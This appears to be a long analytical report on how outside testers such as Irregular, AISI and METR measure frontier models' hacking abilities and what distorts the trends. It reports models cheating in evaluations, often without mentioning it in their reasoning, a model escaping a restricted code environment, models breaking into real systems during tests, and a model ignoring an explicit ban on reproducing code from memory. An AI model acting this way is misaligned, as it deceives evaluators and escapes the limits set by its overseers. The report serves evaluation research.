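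The 226 challenges also overlap, because Irregular pairs the same product with different goals and starting points. One flaw in a database or phone might solve several challenges, so Astra's 86 successes don't mean that it found 86 flaws.

### What the models found

Some of those successes involved zero-days, including several that Sol had missed. Astra found a memory error in the latest version of a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran its own code on the server. Irregular is reporting such findings to the makers of the affected products and has left out the technical details.

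The other two published cases were less dangerous. Astra took over the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would need a second flaw to get through the sandbox. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them.

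Sol had also found zero-days in July. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a database flaw that would typically take an experienced practitioner several days to find and exploit, and a phone flaw that let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of these flaws, so a model could find serious zero-days in real products by the spring. Astra's results show that this ability became much more common.

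In another challenge, Sol escaped from a restricted environment for running code by using a flaw that the developers had already fixed in the project's public source code. They had added the fix 55 minutes before the test began, and it reached users four days later, in the next release. Sol found the fix in the code, guessed correctly that the installed version still had the flaw, and escaped about four hours into the test. This would be as useful to an attacker as finding a new flaw, though a test designer would hesitate to count it as discovery.

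Irregular also estimates cost. A December 2025 entry in Irregular's *Publications* describes the company's measure, the expected cost per success on a challenge:

*cost per success* = *cost per attempt* / *success rate*

If an attempt costs $100, raising the success rate from 15% to 38% lowers the expected cost of one success from about $670 to about $260. Irregular found that Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than Sol's, but it assumed that both models cost the same per token. Under that assumption, Astra's runs were cheaper because they used fewer tokens, which is a sign of skill. An attacker's costs would also depend on OpenAI's actual prices.

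### Irregular's results over time

In December 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reported that the best models had scored near zero on its hard atomic tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Each score is an average over the leading models at that date. Irregular also improved the software around the models during this period, so part of the rise comes from that. In the same report, scores on Cybench, the public set of competition problems, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025.

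For OpenAI's models since then, Irregular has published scores for each skill:

| Model | Date | Network attacks | Vulnerability research | Evasion | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 79% | 80% | 49% | None solved |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 86% | 72% | 53% | None solved |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 100% | 92% | 54% | More solved than by GPT-5.4 |
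| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 of 11 solved, 28% average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later figures | September 2026 | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% average |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 solved, 59% average |

Sol has two rows, and its atomic scores are four to six points lower in September than in July. Either Irregular changed the tests or results vary from run to run, so differences of about five points between other models mean little. Evasion scores barely changed in nine months, staying between 49% and 56%, while network attack scores rose from 79% to 100%.

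FrontierCyber changed even more. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in July and 34 of 226 in September. The 29 extra challenges probably don't explain the whole increase, because Sol would have had to solve 15 of them, far above its overall success rate. Irregular may have used a better scaffold, or some flaws may have become public in the meantime. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's July result would show a fourfold improvement, but on the September version Astra's score is 2.5 times Sol's.

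CyScenarioBench had 11 scenarios in July, 10 in September and 13 in October. In November 2025, Irregular wrote that no model it had tested could solve any of the scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex the next month also reported that the model solved none, and suggested that a different scaffold might bring out more ability. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex used another scaffold, OpenAI's Codex program with web search, but the model still solved none.

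GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026 (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026), was the first model reported to complete any of the scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports "some completed" scenarios and a clear improvement over GPT-5.2. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more scenarios than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success.

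However, Irregular has since described the winter models more favourably. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 performed better end to end on CyScenarioBench than GLM-5.2, which solved nothing. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are different versions, but Irregular had called them similar. Irregular most likely later tested GPT-5.2 with a better scaffold or a larger budget. Joint work by AISI and Irregular found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. If the test setup did improve, the zeros at the start of the series are too low and make the later rise look steeper than it was.

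### Why the jump isn't a rate

The step from Sol to Astra took about two months. But Irregular considered Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, from April, so the improvement could equally be said to have taken five months. A yearly rate calculated from two months would be far higher than one calculated from five, even though the evidence about the models is the same.

Before Astra, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did better than OpenAI's Sol on CyScenarioBench. In June 2026, Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on benchmark results, listed Mythos 5 first among nine models, with an average of 36.7%. Astra's odds of success were 3.9 times Sol's but only about 2.5 times those of Mythos 5, assuming the scenarios were of similar difficulty. OpenAI therefore improved on its own earlier model that summer by more than it improved on the industry's previous best.

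Even a complete series of average success rates would be hard to convert into a doubling time like AISI's or METR's, because a success rate can't exceed 100%, whereas task length has no fixed upper limit.

### Memory and the open-weight models

Irregular has tested two of the Chinese open-weight models that the governments evaluated. GLM-5.2 solved difficult atomic tasks but no scenarios or FrontierCyber challenges. It often completed the early stage of an attack but failed to build on it.

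*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 got further, completing three of 13 scenarios at least once and refusing none. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular says closed models made the same progress with GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3. Eight months may overstate the lag, because GLM-5.3 could have solved more scenarios than GPT-5.2 did.

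In a separate test, Irregular put flaws into copies of open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered copy, which is much easier than recognising a flaw in unfamiliar code. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this. In another test, Irregular expressly forbade the model to write out code from memory, but it repeatedly did so.

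Closed models do the same, so planted-flaw tests on public code probably overstate how well models in general can find new flaws. FrontierCyber avoids much of this problem because a model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody has found yet, although it may still be very familiar with the product's code. Astra's zero-days are therefore stronger evidence that a model can find new flaws than a high score on planted flaws would be.

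### Other outside testers

University researchers and companies have run their own comparisons, mostly with public tasks. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, an academic study, tested ten models from seven providers on 200 hacking-competition problems from New York University. Claude 4.5 Opus solved the most. Giving the models Kali Linux, which comes with hacking tools, instead of ordinary Ubuntu Linux raised their success rate by 9.5 percentage points. The study is good evidence about which models did best under the same conditions, but it covers too short a period to show a trend.

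*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) contains more than 10,000 items across five kinds of test. Models scored about 70% on questions of security knowledge, but only 20–40% in contests where each side attacks and defends, and 22% when the targets were robots. Choosing the right scaffold for a model could improve its results in the attack-and-defense contests by up to 2.6 times. Alias Robotics, a security company that develops its own hacking models, reports their scores on part of the benchmark, so it has an interest in how people read the results.

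CyberGym, a university benchmark, gives models known vulnerabilities and asks them to trigger the faulty code. *GPT-5.5-Cyber gets a real benchmark* (Song, 2026) describes it as part of a public observatory that aims to measure leading models continuously with reproducible tests. The software company noze warns in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that triggering known flaws isn't the same as finding new ones. When the CyberGym researchers looked for new flaws, they got 759 crashes and manually confirmed nine zero-days, about one for every 84 crashes. Counting crashes would therefore greatly exaggerate what a model had found.

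Models are also close to the maximum score on some of these benchmarks. In Doroshenko's June list, GPT-5.5 scores 93.1% on CVE-Bench, a set of web application flaws. CAISI measured 65.6% for GPT-5 on the same benchmark in 2025. The exact gain is uncertain because the two scores come from different testers.

Models score much lower on a benchmark from Turing, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Turing ran six model configurations three times each on 200 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with an average of 31.5%, and 72 tasks went unsolved by all six configurations. Models often recognised a problem but did not meet all the security requirements for solving it. The tasks cover parts of a security worker's job besides attacking, so the scores don't contradict Irregular's near-perfect results on atomic tasks. Turing benefits commercially when a test shows that models still need better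 training.

The American defence contractor Booz Allen ranks models by how far they get through a seven-stage attack, from scouting a network to taking control of it. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the company concludes that one leading model can complete all seven stages by itself against a real network. It calls the ranking a "Cyber Weapon Index" and urges the United States to speed up AI for both attack and defence, which is work that defence contractors do. The test result is consistent with AISI's, but the name and the recommendations go beyond what a ranking of models can support.

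XBOW sells an AI system that tests customers' computers for security flaws. Irregular cites XBOW's report that the system reached first place on the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies reward people for reporting flaws. Companies had to accept the reports, which makes this a more realistic test than a competition problem. But rank also depends on the number of reports, and an AI system can work on far more targets than a person can, so first place doesn't show that the system was better than the best human at finding any particular flaw.

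### Comparison with the government institutes

Irregular and AISI broadly agree on how models have progressed. Both saw models start to solve their hardest narrow tasks in 2025, and now find that the best models solve nearly all of the easier ones. They also found a large difference between Sol and Astra, in AISI's case on Zero Energy.

Irregular placed the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Opus 4.6, as AISI and CAISI did on hacking tasks. It also found that GLM-5.2 was weaker over long attacks, as AISI had on "The Last Ones". This agreement is quite persuasive because Irregular and AISI used different simulated networks.

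Irregular helped AISI build its advanced narrow tasks, according to The Decoder, so similar results from the two on those tasks may partly reflect similar ideas about what to test. FrontierCyber provides more independent evidence because it uses flaws from real products rather than flaws created by test designers.

Irregular's tests have had faults too. OpenAI says a configuration error gave models internet access in hacking-competition tests that Irregular had meant to isolate. In August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into real systems during Irregular's tests. Internet access could also raise a model's score by letting it look things up.

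The testers differ most on how close the models are to reliable attacks. On AISI's Zero Energy range, Astra took over the network every time and Sol never did. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%. A single range can easily produce all-or-nothing results, because a model either has the skills that network requires or lacks them. Irregular averages over ten different attacks, some of which may require skills that Zero Energy doesn't, such as deceiving employees. Irregular's average is the better guide to how a model would do against a variety of targets, although all of those targets are simulated.

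AISI describes Zero Energy as a more secure network, whereas Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both can be right, because a company network has little in common with a phone or a database, and the testers don't share a definition of "hardened". According to Socket, OpenAI's testers got Astra to exploit a hardened operating system kernel within 12 hours. Irregular's finding is therefore best read as a limit on what Astra did in Irregular's tests, not as evidence that hardened systems are safe from it.

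Irregular adds most to the government evidence by testing whether models can avoid detection, since AISI's published ranges have no defenders. Its scores suggest that OpenAI's models did not get better at avoiding detection between December 2025 and September 2026, even though they became able to complete most of Irregular's simulated attacks.

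## What in the test setup can make a trend look too fast or too slow?

A test can understate every model's ability and still give the right growth rate, as long as it understates old and new models by the same factor. The trend goes wrong only when that factor changes between generations. Suppose a tester measures a fraction *f*₀ of the true time horizon for the models at the start of a trend, and a fraction *f*₁ for the models at the end, *M* months later. Then the measured and true doubling times are related like this:

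1/*D*(measured) = 1/*D*(true) + log₂(*f*₁/*f*₀)/*M*

If a test measures the newest models' time horizons at half their true length but measures the oldest models' correctly, the trend will be missing one doubling. Horizons that actually doubled four times in a year, or every three months, would appear to have doubled three times, or every four months.

Token caps, tests that are too easy, cheating, and too little effort to get the best out of a model can all shift this fraction. They don't all bias the trend in the same direction.

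### Token budgets

Until late 2025, the token cap made little difference, because models that got stuck rarely recovered and longer runs mostly just cost more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes how this changed. AISI and Irregular each tested older and newer models on some of their own private tasks, with far higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each turn being one round of acting and reading the result. Both let the models condense their earlier work so that long attempts would stay within the amount of text a model can handle at once.

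Both generations of models did better with a larger token budget, but those from November 2025 onwards gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a little over five points for each of about 4.6 doublings, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens. A single attempt at the 50-million limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the expense comes from running many tasks several times.

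A fixed token cap limits newer models more because they can do longer tasks, which use more tokens. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, even in the successful run that uses the fewest. It also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The rule of thumb rises faster than the estimate, so neither is precise, but both suggest that a cap of 2.5 million tokens starts to limit models on tasks of around an hour. An older model that can only do ten-minute tasks fails hour-long ones regardless of the cap, while a newer model might be able to solve them but run out of tokens first. On the range "The Last Ones", no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

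A larger token budget greatly lengthens measured time horizons. One recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. For the best models in summer 2026, the horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. This is why AISI's trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

These figures are roughly consistent. At 79 days per doubling, the middle of the range for the smaller budget, a year contains 4.6 doublings. A trend 60% steeper gives 7.4 doublings a year. The difference of 2.8 doublings is a factor of seven, the same as the gap between two hours and 14. The extra tokens would therefore have made almost no difference to the best models a year earlier.

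McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on AISI's narrow tasks, including OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens. Their threshold for "still improving" was low, at one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, but older models did gain something. In almost every pair of models, the newer one gained more from extra tokens.

AISI hasn't published a version of the 4.7-month doubling time with the larger budget. Dividing it by 1.6 would be wrong, because the 60% comes from a later set of models. For a rough lower limit, take the extreme case in which the models at the end of that 15-month trend would have gained sixfold, like AISI's 40-minute model, and the models at the start would have gained nothing. The doubling time would then fall to about 2.6 months. The true value for a 50-million-token budget is probably between those two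 figures.

Part of the growth in horizons under the low cap of 2.5 million tokens also comes from models using fewer tokens, rather than from being able to do harder tasks. In the regression by McFadyen and colleagues, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve a hacking task of average difficulty, counting only tasks it could solve. Each generation can therefore do more within the same cap. That efficiency would help an attacker who is short of money, while the trend under the 50-million-token cap would matter more to a well-funded one.

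Other studies also find large gains from bigger budgets, though not on every benchmark. Lyptus Research measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success rates on the hacking-competition problems in Cybench, but by amounts that varied widely between models. In the same study, larger budgets did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive benchmark.

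*CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break encryption schemes, varied time instead of tokens. With 16 hours per task instead of two, Anthropic's Mythos 5 solved 47 of the 49 tasks in the first tier, up from 42. The study concludes that the model used the extra time to build and run attacks and did not gain new ability in cryptanalysis. This distinction would matter little to an attacker, but it affects how a rising score should be interpreted.

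A trend can also look too fast if testers give newer models a larger token budget than the older ones had. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing each generation at the same wide range of token budgets. Readers often can't check whether testers did this, because 42 of the 61 published sources the team reviewed, on hacking and other subjects, gave no token limit.

AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a token budget based on the cost per success. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because the model almost never succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for a given model and set of tasks, but it changes as models improve, so it can't replace a common cap in a long-running trend.

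### Test ceilings

AISI also says it keeps the low cap because, without it, the best models pass so many tasks that their time horizons become impossible to calculate. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and all six every time when AISI removed the cap.

A horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to a chosen level, so testers need to observe that drop to measure the horizon. Suppose a model attempts six independent tasks that each take an expert ten hours, and solves them all. The table shows how likely this result would be for four possible horizons, using the logistic curve from the section on growth rates with the steepness *b* set to 1.

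| True 80% horizon | Chance of solving each ten-hour task | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 50% | 2% |
| 10 hours | 80% | 26% |
| 40 hours | 94% | 70% |
| 160 hours | 98% | 91% |

The fitted curve is the one that makes the observed results most likely. Here a longer horizon always makes them more likely, so the best-fitting horizon is infinite. The six successes are good evidence against a horizon of 2.5 hours but can't distinguish 40 hours from 160, so the error bar extends much further up than down.

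A single failed task helps only partly, because AISI calculates the error bands by randomly redrawing its tasks. Some tasks appear more than once in a draw, and any particular task is missing from about 37% of draws. When a draw leaves out the only long task on which GPT-5.5 had a less than perfect score, the model looks as if it never fails at a long task.

AISI has tasks that these models fail. In April, GPT-5.5 failed a third of its attempts at expert tasks, even with 50 million tokens. But it passed the six longest tasks without the cap, so those failures came on shorter tasks or on tasks outside the suite that AISI uses for horizons. To locate the horizon, AISI needs tasks that models fail more often as the tasks get longer.

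The ceiling also weakens the evidence about token budgets. The 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens is longer than AISI's longest task, which takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI had to extend the curve beyond its data. The result depends heavily on the penalty in the fit that keeps the horizon finite. The finding that larger budgets raise horizons is solid because it also holds for models well below the ceiling, but the exact figure of 60% is much less certain.

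A ceiling makes progress in plain success rates look too slow, but it can make growth in horizons look either too fast or too slow. If the best models' true horizon were twice AISI's estimate, a doubling time of 79 days over the past year would become about 65 days, and if it were half the estimate, about 101 days. These figures compare only the two ends of the trend, and a line fitted through all the models would move less. The older 4.7-month estimate is much less vulnerable to this problem.

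Adding longer narrow tasks would improve the horizon estimates more directly than the harder ranges AISI is building, but timing experts on week-long tasks would be slow and expensive.

### Cheating and leaked answers

Hacking tests have rules about what a model may attack. For example, it may attack the target system but not the software that runs the test. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes broke such rules to take a shortcut to the goal. AISI used another AI model as a monitor to search the records of its hacking tests for cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used cases that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed.

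*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for the five models, each with 475 attempts.

| Model | Attempts in which the monitor detected cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 attempts, chance can move a rate by about three percentage points either way, so the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. The monitor misses some cases, so these are minimum rates.

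The table counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. AISI's staff read the records by hand before the institute publishes a capability score, and as far as AISI knows, no successful cheat has counted towards one. This safeguard depends on the reviewers noticing the cheating, which the models often didn't mention in their written reasoning. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

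Cheating distorts a trend mainly if newer models gain more from it than older ones did. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tries to cheat. If every generation cheated equally often and equally successfully, the effect on the growth rate would be small. But AISI worries that more capable models will cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Undetected cheating would then make progress look too fast.

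CAISI's results give some support to this worry. In November 2025, CAISI published the results of a search through its older test records. It also used an AI tool for the search, and people checked the successful cases. On 40 Cybench tasks, it found three cases in which GPT-5 used a solution it had found online, and one in which o3 did. No other model succeeded this way, and most of the others were older or weaker. Failed attempts were far more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task, and no guess was right.

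In their overview of the findings, Hamin and Edelman estimate that at least 0.3% of Cybench attempts succeeded through cheating. The effect on GPT-5's score could be larger, depending on how often it attempted each task. Three false successes would add 7.5 percentage points if it attempted each of the 40 tasks once, but only 0.75 points if it attempted each one ten times. GPT-5 led Kimi K2 Thinking by more than 33 points on Cybench in CAISI's results from the same month, so cheating on this scale can't explain the gap.

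The problem was bigger on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where at least 4.8% of attempts succeeded through cheating. The models produced the effect that the scoring software checked for without exploiting the flaw they were supposed to use. On this test, the older GPT-4o and o1 cheated as well as o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. A loophole that older models also find raises the starting point of a trend, which can make progress look slower than it was. CVE-Bench's developers have since closed several loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt the changes. Scores from before and after the changes would not be quite comparable, and a new model could look weaker only because it took a stricter test.

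A mistake in the test can have a similar effect without any cheating. CAISI once left the answer to a Cybench task in a file that the models could reach, and AISI's configuration error on Zero Energy gave models access they were supposed to gain on their own.

Cheating can distort a time horizon far more than an average score, because horizons depend heavily on a few long tasks. In tests of software work, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. Its estimate of the model's 50% horizon depends on how it treats the attempts that involved cheating.

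| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | |

The most generous rule gives a result at least 24 times as high as the strictest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. At METR's pace since 2023, one doubling every 4.3 months, that is about 20 months of progress. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which brings back the ceiling problem. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

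Counting cheats as successes overstates what a model can do, but counting them as failures can understate it, because a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Neither rule is obviously right for measuring a trend. A tester who changes rules partway through, or monitors newer models more strictly, will create a jump or dip unrelated to ability.

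### Getting the best out of a model

Testers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform as well as it can. It includes writing good instructions, building a suitable scaffold, getting past refusals and allowing enough attempts. Weak elicitation nearly always lowers scores, but its effect on a trend is harder to predict.

AISI uses a simple scaffold for its narrow tasks and hasn't published how much a better one would raise its scores. The gains from better tools and scaffolds in the academic study of 200 competition problems and in CAIBench suggest the increase could be considerable.

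Scaffolds probably matter most on long attacks. GPT-5.2-Codex solved none of Irregular's simulated attack scenarios, but Irregular observed that the model was unreliable at ordering and adapting hacking techniques over a long attempt, rather than lacking particular techniques. A scaffold that keeps notes and tracks progress might help with this, so a score of zero is weak evidence that a model has no ability at all.

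A simple scaffold makes the trend look too fast if newer models can plan and keep notes without help, because it holds them back less than it held back their predecessors. But if newer models are also better at using elaborate tools, a simple scaffold can hold them back more and make the trend look too slow. None of the testers has published a comparison across several generations that would show which effect is larger on hacking tasks. The direction of the error is clearer when testers improve the scaffold as they go, as Irregular did in 2025. The trend then looks too fast because newer models have better tools as well as more ability.

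A model scores lower when it refuses tasks it could do. AISI reduces this problem by switching off the developers' hacking filters. It had little trouble with refusals from open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused narrow tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. A tester who counted every refusal as a failure could mistake a more cautious model for a less capable one.

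AISI also says its results probably understate the ability of open-weight models slightly, because it did nothing specific to improve their performance. Their lag behind closed models may therefore be a little shorter than its estimate of four to seven months. It could be shorter still for attackers who retrain an open-weight model for hacking, but AISI didn't measure this.

The number of attempts can affect a score as much as any of these factors. GPT-5.5's score on expert tasks was 24 points higher when AISI counted every task the model solved at least once in five attempts than when it averaged over attempts. Testers can use either method to measure a trend if they use the same one throughout.

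The number of attempts may also affect older and newer models differently. McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with splitting them among ten shorter ones. At the largest budgets they tried, splitting raised the average success rate by 2.8 to 28.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Newer models generally gained less, and a few did worse. If the same is true of hacking, tests that allow only one attempt understate older models' ability more than newer models' and make progress look slightly too fast, which would partly offset the effect of the token cap. But none of the five benchmarks was about hacking, and the two on which splitting helped most tested medical questions and general expert knowledge, where the model has no system to work on. Hacking is more like the software and mathematics benchmarks, where the gains were 2.8 to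 6.3 points.

AISI has measured the effect of only one of these distortions, the token cap, on a hacking trend across several models. The table lists all the distortions and the published figures they affect.

| Distortion | Published figure it affects | Likely error | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low token cap | AISI's 4.7-month doubling time | Progress looks too slow for attackers with larger budgets | Trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, for the past year's models |
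| Test ceiling | AISI's doubling times for the past year, 67–91 days and 40–50 days | Either direction | Unknown; a twofold error in the newest horizons would turn 79 days into about 65 or 101 |
| Cheating and leaked answers | METR's software doubling time of about four months, if it includes models like GPT-5.6 Sol | Too fast if cheats count as successes, possibly too slow if they count as failures | At least a 24-fold difference in one model's horizon |
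| Weak elicitation | AISI's four-to-seven-month lag for open-weight models | Lag looks too long | Slight, according to AISI, which gives no figure |

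## What were the testers not given, and what could they not conclude?

Testers can raise a token cap or write harder tasks themselves, but they can't do much about a model they never received, a filter the developer won't switch off, or a result they may not publish. These limits mostly weaken claims that a model can't do something, comparisons between developers, and estimates of how fast models are improving. They don't invalidate a model's successes. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a completed task proves a model can do at least that much, though not that it could do the same in another setting.

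### How testers get access

Access is voluntary in both countries. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies agreed that governments should test their models before release, and AISI began testing soon afterwards. AISI's blog lists several later arrangements, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026 that covers tests of high-risk abilities.

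An agreement doesn't guarantee a public result. As of late October 2026, no title or summary on AISI's blog had named a Google or Microsoft model, and the closed-weight models in AISI's hacking studies came from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI may simply not have considered Google's and Microsoft's models strong enough. In October 2024, it said it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. Whatever the reason, readers can't tell from AISI's hacking studies whether Google is ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI, level with them or behind.

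Testers often get a version of the model that the public will never use. It may be an unfinished checkpoint, and the developer may have agreed to turn off its "cyber classifiers", which are separate filters that detect and block hacking requests. Even without these filters, the model can still refuse requests because the developer trained it to, so testers may not see everything it can do.

Developers can also change the terms of outside tests. In August 2026, after incidents during such tests, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on their scope and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Tighter terms might be sensible, but a future model tested with more filters on than its predecessors would refuse more tasks, making progress look slower than it was.

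Some developers can also review a tester's report. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR added that this wasn't true of its other reports. Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention whether OpenAI reviewed it, and the joint British and American report on Kimi K3 doesn't mention any review by Moonshot AI. A review may only remove confidential details, but readers can't rule out that the developer softened a finding unless the tester describes the terms.

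### The American order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026. It calls for a framework that would let companies give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

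Thirty days would be much longer than some tests have lasted so far. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy over four days in November, and the median run took 15.4 hours. Only about six runs of that length fit into four days back to back, so AISI must have run several of its 12 in parallel. That schedule leaves little time to study the first results, correct a fault in the range and start again. With more time, AISI might have been able to fix the configuration error that let the models reach the internal systems.

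The White House met its 1 August deadline for the voluntary AI testing framework but wouldn't disclose who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the testing metrics and the date when companies would start using the framework were also secret. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

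*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, after a White House meeting with large technology companies, that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models. Testers could still download and measure an exempt open-weight model after its release, but they would lose the weeks of testing before it. Those weeks matter more for open-weight models because a developer can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded.

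Developers may also have less choice than "voluntary" suggests. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer in that position might hesitate to refuse a request for early testing, even though the order doesn't require it to agree.

The secrecy about metrics matters most for the growth figures. The American government's results could confirm or contradict the British doubling times if it measured time horizons with AISI's token caps, but the two might not be comparable if it used a different measure. Cybersecurity Dive had also noted that it was unclear which testing standards CAISI would apply under its May agreements with developers.

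### Models that AISI had to wait for

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". According to Kelly, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

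The stated aim of the request was to secure American systems before partner countries received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October, citing the Telegraph, that the administration had later reversed the request. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release about a month later.

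AISI's blog had listed no hacking evaluation of Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna by late October. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test the public version, but AISI would still need the developer's help to switch off the filters. So a delay before release can leave a gap in the data that lasts longer than the delay. The dispute also shows that AISI's trend depends on decisions made in Washington, since every closed-weight model in it comes from an American company.

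### What the missing access ruled out

In April, AISI tested an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which never finished the industrial range, Cooling Tower. Weeks later, a newer checkpoint finished it. AISI's April results could therefore show only that the version it had been given couldn't complete Cooling Tower under the test conditions, not that Mythos Preview in general couldn't. Most tests before release have the same problem, since the developer may continue training the model after the tester has finished.

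Moonshot AI's hosting limited AISI and CAISI's tests of Kimi K3, so the overall hacking score rested on a single exploit benchmark. The two institutes couldn't conclude how good the model was at hacking in general. They also couldn't give a lag in months on AISI's narrow tasks, as they had for GLM-5.2.

UK AISI and CAISI don't explain what the problem with the hosting was. One possibility is confidentiality, because a company that runs a model on its own computers may be able to see the tasks testers send it. This can't be the whole explanation, since only some of the tests were private. Moonshot AI planned to release the weights by 27 July, after which the testers could have run everything on their own machines. But the public report, last updated on 12 August, still gives the score based on one benchmark.

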